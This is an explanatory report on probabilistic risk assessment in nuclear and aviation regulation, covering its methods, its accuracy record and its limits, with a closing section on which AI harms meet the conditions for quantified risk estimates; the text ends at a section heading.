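# Which AI harms can be put into probabilistic risk assessment and which cannot

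## What is probabilistic risk assessment, and what do regulators do with its numbers?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) lists the accidents a system could have and calculates how likely and how severe each would be. It became prominent in the Apollo space programme, and the nuclear, chemical and aerospace industries later adopted it (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, 2025). Nuclear and aviation regulators now use its results routinely, and governments have begun to ask AI developers for something similar. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced AI models calls for developers to estimate and model large-scale risks with "state of the art" methods, but it does not define those methods (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). It therefore remains unclear which AI harms can be assessed this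 way.

When a driverless car hits a pedestrian, the crash has a time and a place, and somebody records it. The operator knows how many miles its cars drove that year, so dividing crashes by miles gives a rate. The crash is a discrete harm, meaning a recognisable event. If people slowly stop trusting the news because so much of what they read and watch might be fabricated, that loss of trust is a diffuse harm, which builds up from many small effects. It has no date, there is no obvious count of the occasions on which it could have happened, and several other causes contribute to it. Because of how probabilistic risk assessment calculates risk, a harm must meet certain conditions to be included, one of which is that there is an event to count.

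### Three questions

The standard definition of risk in this field comes from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each thing that can go wrong is a scenario, a chain of events leading from a first cause to a harm. The analyst gives every scenario a likelihood (a probability or frequency over a stated period or number of uses) and a severity (in deaths, money or some other stated measure). The risk is the full list of scenarios with their likelihoods and severities.

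Kaplan and Garrick distinguish risk from hazard, which is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard to everyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowing boat and small in an ocean liner. Probabilistic risk assessment is also distinctive in using numbers. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, contrasts it with qualitative assessment, which generally describes a risk as "small" or as bigger than some other risk.

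### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree traces what could happen after an initiating event, the first thing to go wrong. The tree divides at each safety system or human action that could stop the trouble, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path through the tree is a scenario, and the analyst calculates its frequency by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along the path.

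Imagine an industrial plant that loses its main cooling once in 100 years on average, or 0.01 times a year. It has two backup cooling systems, A and B. Either is enough by itself, B has to start only if A has failed, and each fails once in every 100 demands. The tree then has three ends, with invented costs:

| Scenario | Likelihood per year | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling lost, A starts | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 | $1 million |
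| Cooling lost, A fails, B starts | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.000099 | $50 million |
| Cooling lost, A and B both fail | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 | $5 billion |

Suppose a plant's worst accident happens on average once in a million years. Across a thousand such plants, we would expect about one of these accidents every thousand years. Analysts can estimate this rate even if the accident has never happened, because they work from records of more common failures, such as lost cooling and backups that did not start. This is the method's main attraction, and the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government study of nuclear power plants, was the first to demonstrate it on a large scale.

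Adding the likelihoods from the bottom of the table upwards gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. In any year the plant has one chance in a million of losing $5 billion or more, one in 10,000 of losing at least $50 million, and one in 100 of losing at least $1 million. They preferred this curve to the common formula "probability times consequence", which can make very different risks look nearly equal. By that formula, the $50 million scenario costs an average of $4,950 a year and the $5 billion scenario costs $5,000. But the company could pay for $50 million in repairs, while a $5 billion loss might put it out of business.

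If backup A has a long test record, the analyst can get the figure of one failure in 100 demands by counting failures. If it does not, the analyst can use a fault tree to calculate the figure from the failure rates of the backup's parts. The analyst puts the unwanted outcome, the "top event", at the top of the tree and works backward to what could have caused it. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1982 called this the "how could it happen" approach. The causes join at logic gates. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, so the analyst adds the probabilities if they are small. At an AND gate, every cause must be present, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities, provided that the causes are independent.

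Suppose backup A fails if its pump does not start (5 times in 1,000), its valve sticks (4 in 1,000) or its power supply is dead (1 in 1,000). An OR gate joins the three causes, and their probabilities add up to 10 in 1,000, the same one in 100 used in the event tree. Backup B is identical. The top event, "no backup cooling", sits above an AND gate because it requires both backups to fail, so its probability is one in 100 times one in 100, or one in 10,000.

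The multiplication is correct only if the failure of A makes the failure of B no more likely. Suppose both backups draw on the same power supply, which fails once in 1,000 demands and disables both. Each backup still fails once in 100 demands overall, so testing them separately would show nothing unusual. Both also fail through unrelated pump or valve faults in about 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.00008, of demands. Together, these add up to a failure of both backups in about 0.00108 of demands, compared with 0.0001 from simple multiplication. The expected frequency of the accident rises from once in a million years to about once in 93,000.

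Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Shared power is easy to find, because a careful analyst will see it on the wiring diagram. Other common causes include a flood, a technician who makes the same mistake on both valves, and a programming error copied into both controllers. The more a calculation lowers the probability of failure by multiplying small numbers, the more it depends on the failures being independent. In the plant above, a shared cause that accounts for a tenth of each backup's failures makes the answer wrong by a factor of eleven.

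### Chance and ignorance

A figure such as "once in 100 demands" involves two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance, which no amount of testing removes. Even someone who knew the exact rate could not say whether the pump will start tomorrow. The other is ignorance, which more evidence reduces. The rate may be wrong because the test record is short or comes from a different model of pump. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge. They say that a lack of data is a reason to use probability rather than refuse it, because there is nothing else to use when data are too few.

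Their remedy is to replace the single frequency with a curve that shows how much weight the evidence gives to each possible frequency. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells the analyst how to redraw the curve:

p(φ | E) = p(φ) × p(E | φ) / p(E)

Here φ is a possible frequency, E is the evidence, p(φ) is the weight the analyst gave to φ beforehand, and p(E | φ) is the probability of seeing that evidence if φ were true. Dividing by p(E) makes the new weights add up to one. Suppose a turbine shuts down unexpectedly either once in 10 years or once in 100 years on average, and the analyst starts by giving each frequency a weight of 50%. Ten years then pass without a shutdown. If shutdowns occur at random, that record has a probability of 37% at the higher frequency and 90% at the lower, so the weight on the lower frequency rises to 71%. Kaplan and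 Garrick would base the starting weights on general engineering knowledge and the record of similar plants. They held that two rational analysts with the same evidence must arrive at the same curve. But the analysts must also agree on how to turn that background knowledge into starting weights, which is easy for turbines and may be very hard for a new technology.

Kaplan and Garrick used the same tool to answer a well-known objection to the Reactor Safety Study, that nobody can list every scenario. They proposed adding a line to the table for "other" accidents and estimating their frequency from the evidence that none has happened yet. The estimate can't be low, though, unless the record is very long. If an accident nobody has thought of happens on average once in 2,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), there is still about a 60% chance of seeing none in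 a thousand reactor-years.

### What nuclear regulators do with the numbers

Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation, only as part of an option with its own costs and benefits. Regulators nevertheless want a benchmark to compare a calculated risk with. Early nuclear regulators in the United States had none. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, they supposed that certain severe accidents would happen, made pessimistic assumptions about them, and left open how safe is safe enough. Shortly after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, the NRC's expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, recommended that the Commission consider numerical safety goals.

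The committee's 1980 trial version included a goal of no more than one large-scale fuel melt in 10,000 reactor-years. The committee thought earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures would make it difficult to demonstrate a much lower figure with very high confidence. It therefore proposed a separate limit on the chance that a melt, if one occurred, would lead to a large release of radioactivity.

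The safety goals that the Commission adopted in 1986 concern the risk to people. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. The same fraction applies to cancer deaths. The 1986 statement gave no number for core damage (NRC, 1997). In 1987 the advisory committee proposed what is now the best-known number in nuclear safety, a "core damage frequency" of one in 10,000 reactor-years, as a subsidiary objective. At that frequency, a fleet of 100 reactors would average one damaged core per century. In 2000 the NRC declined to make the number a fundamental goal.

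The NRC meant the goals to guide what its rules should demand of plants in general, not to decide whether a particular plant gets a licence. Under the older licensing rules, Parts 50 and 52, PRA largely complements fixed engineering requirements, according to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) by the law firm K&L Gates. PRA has a larger place in Part 53, an optional set of rules for new reactors that took effect on 29 April 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*). *Navigating Nuclear* describes PRA under Part 53 as central to deciding which equipment matters for safety and to planning for emergencies and security. Applicants may also use other systematic methods of evaluating risk, alone or together with PRA (Orrick, *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors*, 2026). Part 53 contains no single number for "safe enough". The Breakthrough Institute's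 *Part 53* counts this as a weakness because, although it gives designers flexibility, it leaves them less certain about what will pass.

A July 2026 proposal from the NRC would give the numbers a more direct role. Operators may already alter a plant without prior approval if, among other conditions, the alteration causes no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let them use calculated risk to show that they meet this condition. *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives the limits. An alteration would have to add less than one core damage accident per two million reactor-years, and the plant's total would have to stay below one per 10,000. Both limits are ten times stricter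 for accidents with a large early release of radioactivity. The operator would still have to keep adequate safety margins and several layers of protection.

Draft guidance issued with the proposal would also sort initiating events by frequency. Designers would use traditional, deliberately pessimistic analysis for events expected at least once in 10,000 reactor-years. They could use realistic assumptions for events between one in 10,000 and one in a million, and could generally leave out rarer ones. The distinction between chance and ignorance matters here because the NRC staff would compare these thresholds with the upper 95% confidence bound on an event's frequency, not the best estimate. An event with a best estimate of once in 30,000 reactor-years but an upper bound of once in 5,000 would get the pessimistic analysis. The proposal was not yet final on 22 October 2026, when the NRC described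 a different rule as its first major reactor rule change completed under the same presidential order, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

### What aviation regulators do with the numbers

For large passenger aeroplanes, US law sets the standard in words: a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. The number that goes with those words is in guidance, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), also known as AC 25.1309-1B, which replaced a version from 1988. Manufacturers may propose other ways of showing that they comply. The FAA matches each level of severity with the highest probability that it will tolerate:

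| Failure condition | Typical effect | Term | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

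The one-in-a-billion limit comes from a division set out by the International Federation of Airworthiness. The target is less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours. A large aeroplane is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause such an accident, and each gets an equal share of the target, so the limit applies to each condition and not to the aeroplane as a whole. A type with 1,000 aeroplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours. At the limit, any one catastrophic condition would have about a 9% chance of happening in those hours, which fits the FAA's description of an event not expected in the life of the type. If all 100 conditions were exactly at the limit, nine accidents would be expected over the life of the type.

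Manufacturers use these figures to decide how much backup equipment a function needs, and the figures can also determine how often someone must check it. Some failures stay hidden until a second one exposes them. If a hidden failure could contribute to a disaster and the designer cannot practically eliminate it, one acceptable approach is to schedule checks so that the failure rate multiplied by the time between them is at most one in 1,000. A part that fails unnoticed once in 100,000 hours would then need a check at least every 100 hours.

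The FAA treats common-cause failure more bluntly. It tells designers to assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to make sure that the result is not catastrophic. If the manufacturer cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA counts them as a single failure. By that standard, a failure of the power supply shared by the two cooling backups is a single failure that disables both, and a low calculated probability would not excuse it.

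Elsewhere in the design, the FAA treats a calculation that meets the limits as some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough. It generally wants more than a calculation to support a claim that something is extremely improbable, because the inputs and methods are uncertain. It expects the manufacturer to justify the data and assumptions and to support them with engineering judgement.

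## How accurate have the numbers been, and what do nuclear and aviation regulators leave out?

The Reactor Safety Study, often called WASH-1400, estimated the frequency of an accident that had not yet happened at any commercial reactor of the kind it studied. An earlier government report, WASH-740 (1957), estimated how much damage the largest accidents could do but not how often they would happen, because experts did not think their frequency could be estimated.

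Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, led the three-year, $3 million study. According to an NRC history, some AEC officials wanted fault trees to prove that reactors were safe. The study's central estimate was one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years. The data behind it were thin, but the executive summary presented the low accident probabilities with more confidence than the calculations justified.

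### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Later attacks on the study included *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. In July 1977 the NRC appointed a review group of the study's past critics and defenders, led by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the study a conscientious and honest effort and considered its event trees and fault trees sound. They could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that its error bounds, the ranges that should contain the true values, were "greatly understated". They attributed this to a shortage of data, an inability to quantify common-cause failures, and some incorrect statistical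 methods. In a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

The study erred in both directions. It probably understated the risk from common-cause failures, and Lewis and colleagues did not accept its conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added almost nothing to the risk. But the analysts also chose many pessimistic values out of regulatory habit, and they did not account for operators' ability to improvise. When a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled much of the emergency cooling equipment in 1975, the operators found other ways to get water to the core.

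Industry disputed the verdict on the error bounds. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which American utilities fund, had done its own review of the study. According to *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, the study's figures were probably too pessimistic, and if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. But Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis group, doubted that the method could be used to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the operating record alone could establish.

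On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate. Ten weeks later, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Analysts call this kind of disturbance a transient and expect plants to have them. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open, so cooling water drained out of the reactor. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

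The Reactor Safety Study had named transients, small losses of coolant and human error as important contributors to the risk. Less than seven months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. The study's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years is harder to judge. American reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by the time of the accident, so the estimate implied about a one in 40 chance of a melt in that period. With only one accident, we can't tell whether the estimate was too low or the industry was unlucky.

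### Predicted and observed accidents

The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, we would expect one core melt in that time. There have been at least five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. But the three at Fukushima had a single cause, a tsunami that flooded the backup power supplies, so it is also reasonable to count three accidents. The choice matters a good deal:

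| What is counted | Count | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many at one in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melted cores, worldwide | 5 | 1 in 4,000 reactor-years | 0.4% |
| Accidents, worldwide | 3 | 1 in 6,700 reactor-years | 8% |
| Accidents, United States only | 1 | About 1 in 5,000 reactor-years | 22% |

The last column assumes that accidents happen independently, which is false for the three cores at Fukushima. The first row therefore overstates the evidence against the study. Even so, the study's estimate looks low whether one counts cores or accidents. EPRI's "factor of less than four" would allow a rate of up to about one in 5,000. The worldwide rate exceeds that limit if one counts cores, but not if one counts accidents.

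The comparison is open to dispute for other reasons too. The study analysed two American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design without a Western-style containment building. The accident count falls if Chernobyl is left out and rises if it includes older plants where some fuel melted, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Operators also changed their plants and training after Three Mile Island, so the average over sixty years may be a poor guide to a reactor running today. Three accidents also give only a rough estimate of the rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about one in 32,000 reactor-years to one in 2,300. That range includes the study's estimate.

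### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Another way to check a risk assessment is to have several teams do it separately. In the ASSURANCE project, which the European Union funded between 1998 and 2001, seven teams from research institutes, a consultancy, a university and a safety regulator analysed the same ammonia store, using the same documents and site visit. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares their results.

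Six of the teams calculated frequencies for eleven failures that all of them had agreed to include. At first their estimates differed by up to four orders of magnitude. One team expected a certain refrigerated pipe to break once in 2,500 years, and another expected once in 50 million. Some of this came from misunderstandings. For one pipeline, the teams had assumed lengths between 10 metres and a kilometre. The coordinators then fixed the pipe lengths, operating hours and numbers of deliveries, and the teams calculated again:

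| Failure | Highest estimate divided by lowest, first round | With shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch refrigerated pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 8-inch feed pipe leaks badly | 42 | 26 |
| Pressurised storage tank ruptures | 26 | 33 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |

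For seven of the eleven failures, the highest estimate was now no more than 100 times the lowest. The remaining differences came largely from judgement. Teams used different databases of failure rates, or took different numbers from the same database, and they did not all consider the same causes.

The truck's unloading arm shows how this happens. One team divided the failure into four causes: a broken arm, a truck that moves while connected, a defective flange and a badly made connection. It found data only for the broken arm and guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of the total. Without that team's estimate, the ratio would have been 40. The estimate was the outlier but not necessarily the worst, because a truck can drive off with the arm attached even if there is no data on how often that happens.

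The teams also disagreed about severity. In modelling a "catastrophic rupture" of a refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that all the ammonia escaped into the air at once, while others assumed that the outer concrete wall held it. For a ruptured pressurised tank, their estimates of how far the gas would spread at a concentration lethal to 1% of people ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres, so a town planner could have drawn very different safety zones depending on which team's estimate they used.

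These differences carried through to the final risk curves. For an accident expected once in 100,000 years, the estimated number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000, or from 20 to 200 excluding the most pessimistic team's estimate. The coordinators had invented a dense population around the plant to make such differences visible, so the numbers do not apply to the real site.

In an earlier exercise that Lauridsen and colleagues mention, each team gave its own answer an error range much narrower than the spread among the teams' answers. The Lewis group had found much the same fault in the Reactor Safety Study. An analyst can work out how uncertain a pump's failure rate is, but may not notice that an equally competent colleague would have drawn a different tree.

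### Why testing cannot show that a failure is extremely rare

It would be better to measure the rates than to argue about them, and for common failures people do. For very rare ones, the amount of testing becomes impossible. Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing in each of *n* independent trials. The probability of no failures at all is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To get a 95% upper bound on *p*, we find the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

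(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound is about one in 100. If the true probability were higher than that, we would probably have seen a failure.

The same rule works for hours of operation if the failure rate is constant. Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition is less than one failure in a billion hours. To support a claim that a system meets this limit, we would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation. A fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take 1,000 years to reach that total, and a single failure in that time would raise the required hours by more than half.

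Reactors have also run for too little time to check the estimates. When the Lewis group reported, the largest commercial reactors had run for a total of about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. That was only enough to show that melts were rarer than about one in 100 reactor-years, a limit 200 times higher than the study's estimate. To confirm the NRC's later benchmark of one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years, 100 reactors would have to run for 300 years without core damage.

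In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software required to fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights, or once every ten billion hours on average. At that rate, ten copies running side by side would take about 114,000 years, on average, to produce the first failure.

One possible shortcut is to watch a program improve as programmers remove its bugs, and to extrapolate. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli use, the removal of six bugs cut one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs. But each remaining bug shows itself more rarely than the last, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. (That this matches the figure from the 3/*n* rule is a coincidence.)

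Another approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote, as engineers do with redundant hardware. The calculation then assumes that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), is that some inputs are difficult, so an input that makes one team's version fail is more likely to make another's fail.

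A reasonable amount of testing would not reveal the problem either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If two versions fail independently, they should fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failures, even though the calculated rate of joint failure would be a thousand times too low.

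Hardware can fail in the same way. In June 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 near Java, but the crew restarted them. Downer (2009) argues in *When Failure is an Option* that relying on redundancy leads regulators to make imperfect predictions of how much safety it adds.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether Bayes' theorem could help, by combining a short test with other evidence. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, the probability that a system will run for another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is

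t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and about one chance in 1,000 of running another million. For an observer to give even odds of a million failure-free hours after such a short test, nearly all of their confidence would have to come from what they believed before it.

Airliners seem to be about as safe as the regulations require. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), the sociologist John Downer argues that reliability calculations for new aircraft cannot work in principle but do work in practice, because of how the industry manages its designs. Manufacturers change designs slowly, airlines fly them for enormous numbers of hours, and investigators study every crash, so most of a new aeroplane's design has a long record before the aeroplane first takes off. Reactors are fewer and more varied, and have had far fewer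 accidents to learn from. Downer therefore doubts that the success of the aviation numbers is a reason to trust the nuclear ones.

### Software has an assurance level instead of a probability

Aviation regulators do not claim to know how often software will fail. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours excludes software faults. The calculation covers equipment failures, while how rigorously software must be developed depends on how much harm its failure could do.

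The main standard, DO-178C, has five levels, from Level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to Level E for software with no effect on safety. A developer has to meet 71 objectives for Level A and 26 for Level D, the lowest level with any objectives. The objectives include tracing requirements through to the code, reviewing the design and measuring how thoroughly the tests exercise the program. At Level A, the tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The standard gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its explanation that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

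Other industries are more willing to quantify software reliability. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety electronics, recommends statistical testing, though it notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate. For continuously operating functions, its top level requires less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this rate would take 300 million hours without a failure.

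Nobody can convert an assurance level into a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini show that the statistical evidence for a development method is usually weak. If a method has produced ten systems and all ten proved reliable enough, an observer with no other information should still give the next one a 1 in 12 chance (about 8%) of falling short. Rigorous development also does little about mistakes in the requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, much as specified.

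### Nuclear security assumes an attacker instead of estimating a frequency

The Reactor Safety Study left out sabotage. Lewis and colleagues called the omission "deliberate, and proper", because nobody could estimate the probability of sabotage with any confidence. The study still concluded, drawing on other work, that the worst sabotage should do no more harm than the worst accident, since thick walls and emergency cooling protect against both. Lewis and colleagues added that a saboteur could much more easily force a shutdown and expensive repairs than melt the core.

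For security, the NRC uses a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat. The details are secret, but the public version includes a well-trained armed group, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. Plant owners design their fences, guard forces and procedures around this description, and mock attackers test them. Inspectors can judge whether the guards would stop such a group without estimating how often such attacks will happen.

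Someone still has to decide how strong the hypothetical attackers should be. The NRC strengthened them after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but did not include a deliberate crash by a large aircraft, which it left to other measures and to the military and aviation authorities. The debate over that choice concerned both what terrorists might do and what a private company can reasonably defend against.

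### Finding weak points and comparing designs

Defenders of PRA reply that its other results were always more useful than the final number. After a year studying the Reactor Safety Study's faults, the Lewis group still recommended that the NRC use the method more widely and adopt it faster. The group advised against relying on absolute probabilities unless the data were adequate, but it thought the relative importance of different accidents should guide research, inspections and new rules. It also thought event and fault trees could show how an accident might unfold even where data were missing.

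The study had already proved useful in this way. It found that the largest contributor to core melts in one type of reactor was a problem with check valves, which are supposed to let water flow in only one direction. The affected reactors had dealt with the problem by the time Lewis and colleagues reported. The engineers could see that the valves were worth fixing without knowing whether the true melt rate was one in 20,000 or one in 4,000.

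The ammonia exercise gives this argument some support. Lauridsen and colleagues report that the six teams largely agreed on which failures were most likely, even though their frequencies differed hugely, and all ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely. The seventh team counted how many independent things had to go wrong before an accident instead of calculating frequencies, and did not consider how strong each barrier was. By that method, the truck's tank was among the most likely to fail.

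A comparison can also be right when the absolute estimates behind it are wrong. If two reactor designs use the same kind of pump and the analyst's failure rate for it is three times too low, both designs will look too safe, but the safer one may still get the lower risk estimate. This holds only when the error affects both designs about equally. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that plant risk studies assume workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows. If that is right, the studies will make a design that depends on quick action by its operators look too safe compared with one that can cool itself.

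## What must be true of a harm before its risk can be calculated?

The nuclear and aviation estimates had serious faults, but they were about clearly defined events. Engineers can confirm that a core has melted, and operators know how many years their reactors have run. For some AI harms, it is not clear what event to count or how to measure exposure to the risk.

Analysts can calculate the risk of a harm if five conditions hold. Each condition comes from earlier work, but the grouping is original to this report.

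1. Event: observers can agree on whether the harm has happened.
2. Exposure: someone can count the occasions on which it could have happened.
3. Baseline: analysts can trace the harm to the AI system by comparing it with what would have happened anyway.
4. Stability: the system and its surroundings stay much the same for the period of the estimate, or analysts can model how they change.
5. Unit: severity has a unit in which one harm can be twice as bad as another.

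A core melt meets these conditions about as well as any accident does. It hardly needs a baseline, because core melts don't happen without reactors. But people can disagree about whether to count the meltdowns of three reactors at Fukushima as one event or three.

### What counts as the event

Climate scientists can define what they want to predict, such as a rise in temperature or sea level, and then model it. *Dark Speculation* (2025) contrasts this with advanced AI, where it is often unclear what an adverse event would look like. One of its examples is a biological weapon designed with AI help. Analysts can name that danger without knowing what the weapon would be or how the harm would unfold.

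The science policy researcher Andy Stirling points out in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (2016) that people can also disagree about outcomes that have already occurred. For example, two doctors might read the same 10,000 chatbot conversations to look for dangerous medical advice, and one might count 20 cases while the other counts 60. Their rates would differ by a factor of three even before accounting for statistical uncertainty.

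Even people who agree about the harm may attach its probability to different events. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) illustrates this with a forecast of a 40% chance of rain. The forecast could mean that it rained on 40% of similar days in the past, or that it will rain for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain.

The choice matters even more for a product with many users. Suppose that a chatbot causes a certain harm once in a million conversations. If the harms are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^n, where *p* is one in a million:

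| What we count | Conversations | Expected harms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| One regular user for a year | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 regular users for a year | 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| The whole service | 1 billion | 1,000 | Almost 100% |

Every row describes the same chatbot. The developer could truthfully say that the risk of harm is negligible for any one user, even though a regulator would also be right to say that the service will cause that harm about 1,000 times.

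The last column is correct only if the harms are independent. Suppose instead that they come only from faulty updates, that one update in 1,000 is faulty, and that a faulty update causes harm in one conversation in 1,000. The average risk per conversation is still one in a million. But if a billion conversations all use the same update, there is a 99.9% chance of no harm and a 0.1% chance of about a million harms. The update is a common cause, like the power supply that the two cooling backups shared.

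Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever interpretation makes their systems look safest. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, since no single one is right for every purpose. A company could also make a system look safe by not collecting data and treating any harm it has not observed as having a probability of zero. By the 3/*n* rule, 10,000 conversations without a harm show only that the rate is probably below three in 10,000, which still allows up to 300,000 harms in a billion conversations.

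### Exposure, baseline, stability and unit

Counting occasions is useful only if they are reasonably alike. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) gives the example of American soldiers in the Philippines, who had a lower death rate than the general population of the United States. The general population includes babies and old people and the army does not, so the lower rate did not show that the Philippines was a healthier place.

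Conversations with a chatbot vary at least as much. If the one-in-a-million harm arises only when someone asks about drug doses, and one conversation in 1,000 is about drug doses, then the rate for those conversations is one in 1,000. A pharmacy that used the chatbot only for questions about doses would see 1,000 times the average rate of harm per conversation.

The baseline, or the risk without AI, matters most when a harm was already common. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a six-step procedure in which analysts quantify this baseline before they estimate how much AI adds to it. If a country has about 1,000 cases of some fraud a year, chance alone will typically move the count by about 30 in either direction, so the annual figures would not reveal an AI tool that added 20 cases. A tool that added 200 would probably show up, but investigators would still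 have to rule out other explanations.

Better records of AI's contribution would help. According to Jackson and colleagues, the common databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record it, even when other sources confirm it. They also expect the baseline to become harder to find, because as people use AI in more of their work, there will be fewer examples of what they can do without it. The only way to measure uplift may then be to recruit participants for an experiment.

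Knight thought that we can predict things only because their properties stay fairly constant or change in ways we can learn. A chatbot that has had 100 million conversations without causing a certain harm probably causes it less than once in 33 million conversations. If the developer then replaces the underlying model, that record is evidence about the new model only to the extent that the two models behave alike. Airliners largely avoid this problem because manufacturers change their designs slowly.

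The conditions in which a harm occurs can change too. Jackson and colleagues point out that most AI risk models describe one likely line of attack against a fixed defence, while real attackers and defenders respond to each other from month to month. Analysts could model those responses, but they would then have many more numbers to estimate.

Finally, severity needs a unit because the analyst has to weigh it against likelihood. A 1% chance of a "severe" harm is worse on average than a 10% chance of a "moderate" one only if the severe harm is more than ten times as bad, and the analyst cannot tell that from the labels. Measuring harm in deaths or dollars allows the comparison, though Gasiola and colleagues note that money suits property much better than freedom of expression.

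### Why general-purpose AI strains the conditions

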